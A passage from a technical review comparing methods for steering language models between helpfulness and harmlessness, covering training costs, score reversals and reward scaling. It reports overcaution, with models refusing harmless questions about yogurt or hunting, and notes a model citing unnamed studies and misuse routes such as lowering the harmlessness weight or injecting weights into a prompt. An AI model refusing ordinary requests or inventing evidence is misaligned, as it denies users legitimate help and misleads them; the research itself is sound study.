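The reason is how it starts, with the singular values and the scale s at zero and the entries of U and V set to random numbers of about 0.02. The AdamW optimiser changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update. In the November runs, the rate started at 0.000001 and decayed along a cosine curve over 500 updates, so a parameter could move by only about 0.00025 in total. U and V would therefore change by about 1%, leaving nine useful trainable numbers in each matrix: the eight singular values and s.

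Even those nine numbers could have little effect. A singular value of 0.00025 multiplied by two entries of 0.02 adds 0.0000001 to an entry of the weight matrix. In LambdaMix, an entry of B that moved just as far would be multiplied by an entry of A of about 0.2, adding 0.00005, or about 500 times as much with the same scaling constant. At Zhong and colleagues' full learning rate, a single update could move a singular value by 0.002, eight times as far as in the whole November run.

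These calculations are rough, and Karouzos and Aletras didn't test Panacea at a higher rate, but the calculations make under-training a much better explanation for the 0.691 than any limit on what singular values can represent. MOC and PRISM may have had a similar problem, since they also finished close to the untrained model on Qwen3.5-9B.

Lee and colleagues gave Panacea a fairer test by trying three learning rates, choosing among them on separate validation data, and training it for more than twice as many GPU hours as MAESTRO. But their highest rate was a twentieth of the original rate, so Panacea might have done better with a wider search.

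The learning rate could also explain why the ranking of Panacea and averaging reversed between 2024 and 2026. The high rate in 2024 may have hurt averaging, whereas the lower rates in the later papers suit averaging but slow Panacea down. A comparison that tuned each method's learning rate separately over the full range would help settle which is better.

### Other tests of averaging

Three more papers from 2026 tested averaging against other methods, but none included MAESTRO or LambdaMix. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab et al., 2026) compared Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context, HoE and Multi-Objective Decoding on Llama 2 7B. Its own method freezes the specialists' adapters and trains a small network to set each layer's mixing proportions based on the text. The method keeps a population of these networks, improves them by random variation and selection, and uses the one that scores best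 under each user's λ.

The new method came first on the helpfulness and safety task, and Rewarded Soups, which uses plain averaging, was the next strongest steerable method overall. Averaging therefore beat HoE here, whereas HoE was slightly ahead on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen3.5-9B. The new method and Rewarded Soups were each run with three seeds and the others with one, so small differences between the others mean little.

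Kong and colleagues also found that using the user's weights, λ, directly as a soup's mixing proportions gave a weighted score on news summaries up to 24.7% lower than the best available proportions did. Some of averaging's weakness in these comparisons may therefore come from the choice of proportions, which a developer can improve without retraining.

It may also help to average models that are closer together. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained adapters for Alpaca-7B at six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness with a multi-objective version of DPO. For a weighting of 0.3, for example, they averaged the adapters trained at 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging neighbouring adapters helped, as did using the nearest one, but neither consistently matched an adapter trained at the target weighting. Each model had only one training run, so this is modest evidence that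 training at the requested weighting still matters when adapters trained at nearby weightings are available.

*Swiss-Knife* (2026), which introduces a method for balancing objectives during generation, found a different weakness in Rewarded Soups. Five of its seven settings were on its Pareto front, but they were bunched together, with a spacing score of 0.0865 compared with 0.0024 for the new method (lower is more even). A user could adjust the weights a lot with little effect and then see a sudden change.

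### Training, storage and serving costs

The table gives costs for two objectives. The runs, responses and adapter sizes are for Karouzos and Aletras's versions on Qwen3.5-9B, and the GPU hours are from Lee and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B. "Merged" means that the developer has added the adapter into the base model's weights for one fixed λ:

| Method | Training runs | Training responses | Adapter parameters | GPU hours | Extra work during generation | Different λ in one batch |
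|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | 8.95 (MAESTRO) | Slightly longer prompt | Yes |
| Panacea | 1 | 32,000 | About 8.3 million | 20.37 | None if merged | Only if unmerged |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | – | None if merged | Only if unmerged |
| Averaging | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | 18.53 | None if merged | Only if unmerged |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | – | About 1.23 times the generation time | Yes, with routers chosen for each request |
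| PRISM | 1 | 32,000 | About 6.6 million | – | Three branches for every token | Yes |
| Separate specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 101.94 for eleven | None if merged | Only if unmerged |

The adapter sizes for Panacea and PRISM are estimates from their ranks, and the generation time for HoE comes from its own paper.

The methods differ most in training time. MAESTRO took less than a tenth of the GPU time needed to train eleven separate models, and about half the time needed for a two-objective soup. Panacea's 20.37 hours partly reflect extra passes through the data. If Lee and colleagues used two passes, as in the original recipe, each pass took about ten hours, which is close to MAESTRO's total. Karouzos and Aletras don't report GPU hours, and training times may differ even with equal numbers of responses, because longer responses take more computation.

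These figures also leave out the search for good settings. Bone Soups needs a value for β, and a prompt-conditioned policy with a fixed distribution of weightings needs a suitable concentration for that distribution. If a developer has to try three values with full runs, a method that nominally needs one run takes three. MAESTRO's adversary removes the search over concentrations but has its own step size, which Lee and colleagues set to 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.

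Storage hardly matters by comparison. LambdaMix's 13.2 million parameters take up about 26 megabytes at two bytes each, while the 9-billion-parameter base model takes up about 18 gigabytes. For almost any developer, doubling the adapter's size would be worthwhile if it improved control.

Prompt conditioning lets users in the same batch have different weightings, which is important for serving. It adds little overhead, since MAESTRO's instructions and weights add fewer than 60 words to each prompt.

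LambdaMix can do the same if the server keeps its adapters separate from the base model. For each request, the server computes both adapters' outputs and adds them in that user's proportions:

$$W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\big(\lambda_1B_1A_1x+\lambda_2B_2A_2x\big)$$

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, two rank-8 adapters need 131,072 multiplications per token, less than 1% of the 16.8 million for W_0. The actual slowdown may be larger, because many small operations use a GPU inefficiently. The same approach works for Panacea and for an average of separately trained adapters.

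With two objectives, PRISM takes about three times as much computation. Liang and colleagues run its branches as one batch to keep the delay per token low, but the extra work still reduces the number of users a busy server can handle at once.

Prompt conditioning also makes changing λ faster if the weights come at the end of the prompt. Servers often store intermediate results for text they have already processed, such as a long document or earlier conversation, and they can reuse the results for everything before the weights. They can't do this with MAESTRO's format, which puts the weights first, or with adapters whose proportions change, because the stored results depend on the old λ. The extra processing is negligible for a short question, but a user who repeatedly adjusts the balance while working on a long document would notice the delay.

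## What choosing a weighting does and does not guarantee

Hypervolume describes the whole set of results a method can reach, but a user picks one weighting λ and expects the answers to match it. How closely they match depends on the method, the request and the reward models.

### Whether a higher weight raises the score

Reversals are the most direct check. Karouzos and Aletras tested eleven weightings, so each objective's weight rises in ten steps. Random noise alone would give about five reversals in ten. It would produce three or fewer about 6% of the time, and one or none about once in 20,000 tries. The table gives the counts on PKU-SafeRLHF:

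| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, helpfulness | Qwen3.5-9B, harmlessness | Four models, both objectives (80 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Averaging | 3 | 1 | 18 |
| HoE | 5 | 3 | 27 |
| Prompt conditioning | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Panacea | 5 | 5 | 38 |
| MOC | 6 | 4 | 38 |
| PRISM | 7 | 5 | 43 |

The results for the last three methods are at the level of noise, probably because the methods barely trained in these runs. Averaging and HoE have good totals largely because of Olmo, where averaging had no reversals and HoE had one. On the three Qwen models, prompt conditioning had 20 reversals in 60 steps and HoE had 26.

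A low count of reversals can also mean that the score never changed. On SynthPAI with the 27-billion-parameter model, PRISM had no reversals on hiding personal clues because its score was identical at all eleven settings. LambdaMix also had no reversals on GSM8K with the same model, but its scores did change. As the weight on accuracy went from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.3% and compliance with the extra instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%.

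Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Meta-Aligner* that Rewards-in-Context (RiC) was volatile, with some scores falling as their weights rose. On harmlessness and humour, RiC did very well at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but its results then worsened. They were comparing RiC with their own method, but the finding is plausible because RiC turns weights into target scores at the edge of its training data.

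### Average behaviour and single answers

These scores are means over many prompts, and a single answer need not follow the mean. Karouzos and Aletras give LambdaMix's answers to a question about popular manipulation techniques in marketing:

| Weight on helpfulness | Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declines and offers ethical strategies instead | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explains false urgency ("Only 2 left!") and warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
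| 1 | Explains price anchoring, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Going from equal weights to full weight on helpfulness raised this answer's harmlessness by 2 points, although mean harmlessness over all the prompts never rose when the weight on harmlessness fell. Training rewards the policy for the average, so individual answers can move in the opposite direction. If a change of setting raised harmlessness by 1 point on 70% of prompts and lowered it by 1 point on the other 30%, the mean would still rise by 0.4 points.

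The prompt also limits what λ can do. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) sampled many responses and concluded that objectives conflict because the prompt restricts which combinations of rewards are achievable. It proposes rewriting training prompts that serve only one objective so that they involve several.

The same weights can produce a full answer to one request and a partial refusal to another. When a user asked which animals they could hunt for fun, the MAESTRO policy of Lee and colleagues, at equal weights, gave a list and advised checking local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it wrote only "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question." *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which a user requested sexually explicit writing. A model trained with a harmlessness weight of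 0.8 refused, and one trained with equal weights also refused but offered a milder romantic scene.

### What "50/50" means

An equal weighting is equal only in the units of the two reward models. Suppose a full answer scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and a cautious answer scores 3 and 4. The second row below doubles every harmlessness score, which doesn't change the order in which the reward model ranks any answers:

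| Harmlessness scores | Full answer at (0.5, 0.5) | Cautious answer at (0.5, 0.5) | Higher weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.5 | Full |
| Doubled | 5.0 | 5.5 | Cautious |

To restore the original balance after the doubling, the user would have to set helpfulness to 0.67. A developer who retrains with a new reward model may therefore change what every slider position means, even if the new model ranks answers exactly as the old one did.

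Normalising each reward separately, as LambdaMix does, removes the dependence on units, but the exchange rate then varies between prompts.

### The worst-served weighting

A good average over all the weightings can hide poor service at some of them. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the weighted score at whichever of the tested weightings came out lowest, and the gap between that score and the highest. Adding the two gives the score at the best-served weighting. The figures are averages over five seeds on BeaverTails:

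| Method | Harmless and helpful, worst | Harmless and helpful, best | Humorous and helpful, worst | Humorous and helpful, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.760 | 1.921 | 1.084 | 2.194 |
| Bone Soups | 0.407 | 2.410 | 0.665 | 2.485 |
| Panacea | 0.315 | 1.560 | 0.196 | 1.543 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.293 | 2.325 | 0.349 | 2.350 |
| RiC | 0.024 | 2.186 | −0.049 | 2.264 |

MAESTRO had the highest minimum score on both pairs, as its adversary is designed to achieve. But its best-served weighting scored lower than that of either soup. The best-served weightings on this task are probably at the ends of the range, so a user who cares about only one objective may be better off with a soup, because each of its specialists trains mostly or entirely on one objective. Panacea's gap between best and worst scores was nearly as small as MAESTRO's, but only because Panacea's best score was low too.

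On summaries, MAESTRO's minimum was −0.282, about level with Rewarded Soups (−0.274) and behind Bone Soups (−0.184). The objectives conflicted less in this task, so the adversary had less to exploit. Lee and colleagues measured how often two reward models gave the higher score to the same response in a pair. The models agreed on 43.6% of pairs for summary quality and faithfulness, fairly close to the 50% expected of unrelated scores, but on only 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness.

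### Control over the score, not the quality

Even when increasing a weight reliably raises the corresponding score, the user gets more of what the reward model measures, which may not be what they want. MAESTRO kept its lead when Lee and colleagues rescored the responses with reward models that no method had trained on, but RiC fell well behind. RiC depends the most on the reward models used in training because it learns to reproduce specific scores from them.

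The retest also exposed a fault in one of the training rewards. At settings that favoured harmlessness, policies trained on HH-RLHF refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high harmlessness scores, but the new one gave them low scores. Every method had this problem. In the harmlessness-heavy half of every HH-RLHF front, putting more weight on harmlessness lowered both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores under the new reward models.

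Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are genuinely harmful and should be refused. That is mostly fair, but the hunting question comes from BeaverTails, and hunting is legal in many places. Part of the measured conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness may also arise because the reward model gives higher scores to refusals of harmless questions. Those scores will conflict with a helpfulness model's scores even where the two qualities don't conflict.

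Putting all the weight on helpfulness can cause a similar problem. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful. With this weighting, the model agreed that they were more likely to be unfaithful and cited "a number of studies" without naming any. With equal weights, it replied that it didn't have enough evidence. A reward for thorough, factual-sounding answers can favour the first reply whether or not the studies exist.

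### Lowering the harmlessness weight

A user who can raise the harmlessness weight can usually lower it too. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that this may produce more harmful responses, and recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful outputs before deployment and restrict them where needed. In one example, the model guided by PARM listed ways to commit insurance fraud when all the weight was on helpfulness.

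A developer who hosts the model can enforce a minimum weight, for example by rejecting any λ with less than 0.3 on harmlessness. This is easiest when λ sets the adapters, because users have no access to them. A prompt-conditioned policy receives its objective weights as text, so a user could try writing a second set into the question. But anyone who downloads the adapters can mix them in any proportions. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), which lets a model follow different written safety rules, recommends giving only authorised users direct access to such models and reviewing changes to the rules.

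A minimum weight doesn't limit how harmful any one answer can be. In the marketing example, a minimum of 0.5 would have ruled out the answer that scored 7.8 for harmlessness and allowed the one that scored 5.8.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) replaces the harmlessness weight with a threshold. Its method, SITAlign, looks for the most helpful response whose expected harmlessness is at least b. For each possible next token z, it estimates the final helpfulness Q_1(z) and harmlessness Q_2(z) by sampling ways the response might continue, then chooses the token from

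$$\pi(z)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_1(z)+\mu\,Q_2(z)}{\beta}\right),\qquad \mu\ge 0$$

SITAlign sets μ, the weight on harmlessness, automatically. It approximates the value because computing it exactly at every token would take too long. If a response would meet the harmlessness threshold anyway, the ideal μ is zero and harmlessness has no influence, so a question about yogurt should get a plain answer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4 as judge, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than Multi-Objective Decoding's.

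The constraint applies to an expected score, though. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous request scores −20 for harmlessness, a cautious one scores −6, and the threshold is −12. A model that gave the full answer 42% of the time and the cautious one otherwise would still meet the threshold.

Reward thresholds also let some harmful answers through. The threshold of −12 comes from a test with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, in which GPT-4 judged just over 90% of the responses above that score harmless. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) found a similar pattern with another safety score. The share of safe responses rose steeply up to the threshold and then levelled off at about 90%, so a stricter threshold would have removed few of the remaining failures. A developer who needs a firmer limit would have to add a separate check on the finished answer.

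### Weights inferred from the prompt

Some systems choose the weights themselves. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, a different team from the one behind GDPO, argue that users often can't tell which weights suit a request, such as one for advice on a sensitive political topic. They train a small network to predict the weights from the prompt. Its training targets come from responses that human raters preferred. Every reward model scores the preferred response, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

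$$w_i=\frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}}$$

With scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness and τ = 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

The formula depends on the reward scales more than a weighted sum does. Adding 1 to every helpfulness score would not change which response is best under a weighted sum, but it would raise the formula's helpfulness weight from 0.73 to 0.88. A high score also doesn't mean an objective matters for the request. A good answer about yogurt may score high on harmlessness just because the subject is harmless, and the network would then learn to give harmlessness a large weight where it is least needed.

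The method still gave good results. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with inferred weights won 63.5% of comparisons against a fixed GPT-4 model, compared with 44.2% for one trained with equal weights. The equal-weights baseline was weak, since supervised fine-tuning alone reached 48.5%. The best of the other methods reached 62.0%. Liu and colleagues also present a theorem that inferred weights beat fixed ones, but as stated it gives only lower bounds on how far each approach falls short of the optimum, which can't show that either shortfall is small.

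Xu and colleagues train the weight network together with the policy. The policy answers under the predicted weights and learns from its highest-scoring responses. The network then adjusts its weights to make those responses more likely, with a pull toward the softmax weights above. Using only the softmax weights during this stage gave worse results than using random weights. This counts against the idea that the right balance can be inferred from reward scores, although these scores were for the policy's own responses, not for responses that people preferred.

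Their design also limits what the weights can do. The weights produce a vector that the model adds to its internal state just before the output layer. For a given λ, this raises or lowers each word's score by an amount that depends on the word but not on the context.

Inferred weights are convenient for users and may give a better balance than they would have picked. Both systems can still let users set the weights themselves. When the systems infer the weights, they use only the prompt, so a child and a chemist who type the same question get the same balance. Users may also not know which weights the system applied.

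Hiding the slider doesn't prevent misuse either, because the wording of the request influences the weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) demonstrates a related risk with a reward model that infers preferences from a few examples. The model came to prefer harmful behaviour when the researchers reversed the safety labels in those examples. They recommend restricting access to unsafe examples, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters active whatever preferences the model infers.

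In *MATO* (2026), the user gives initial weights, which stay in the prompt, and the system adjusts a second set of weights as it generates each part of the response. The user therefore doesn't control the final balance between objectives.
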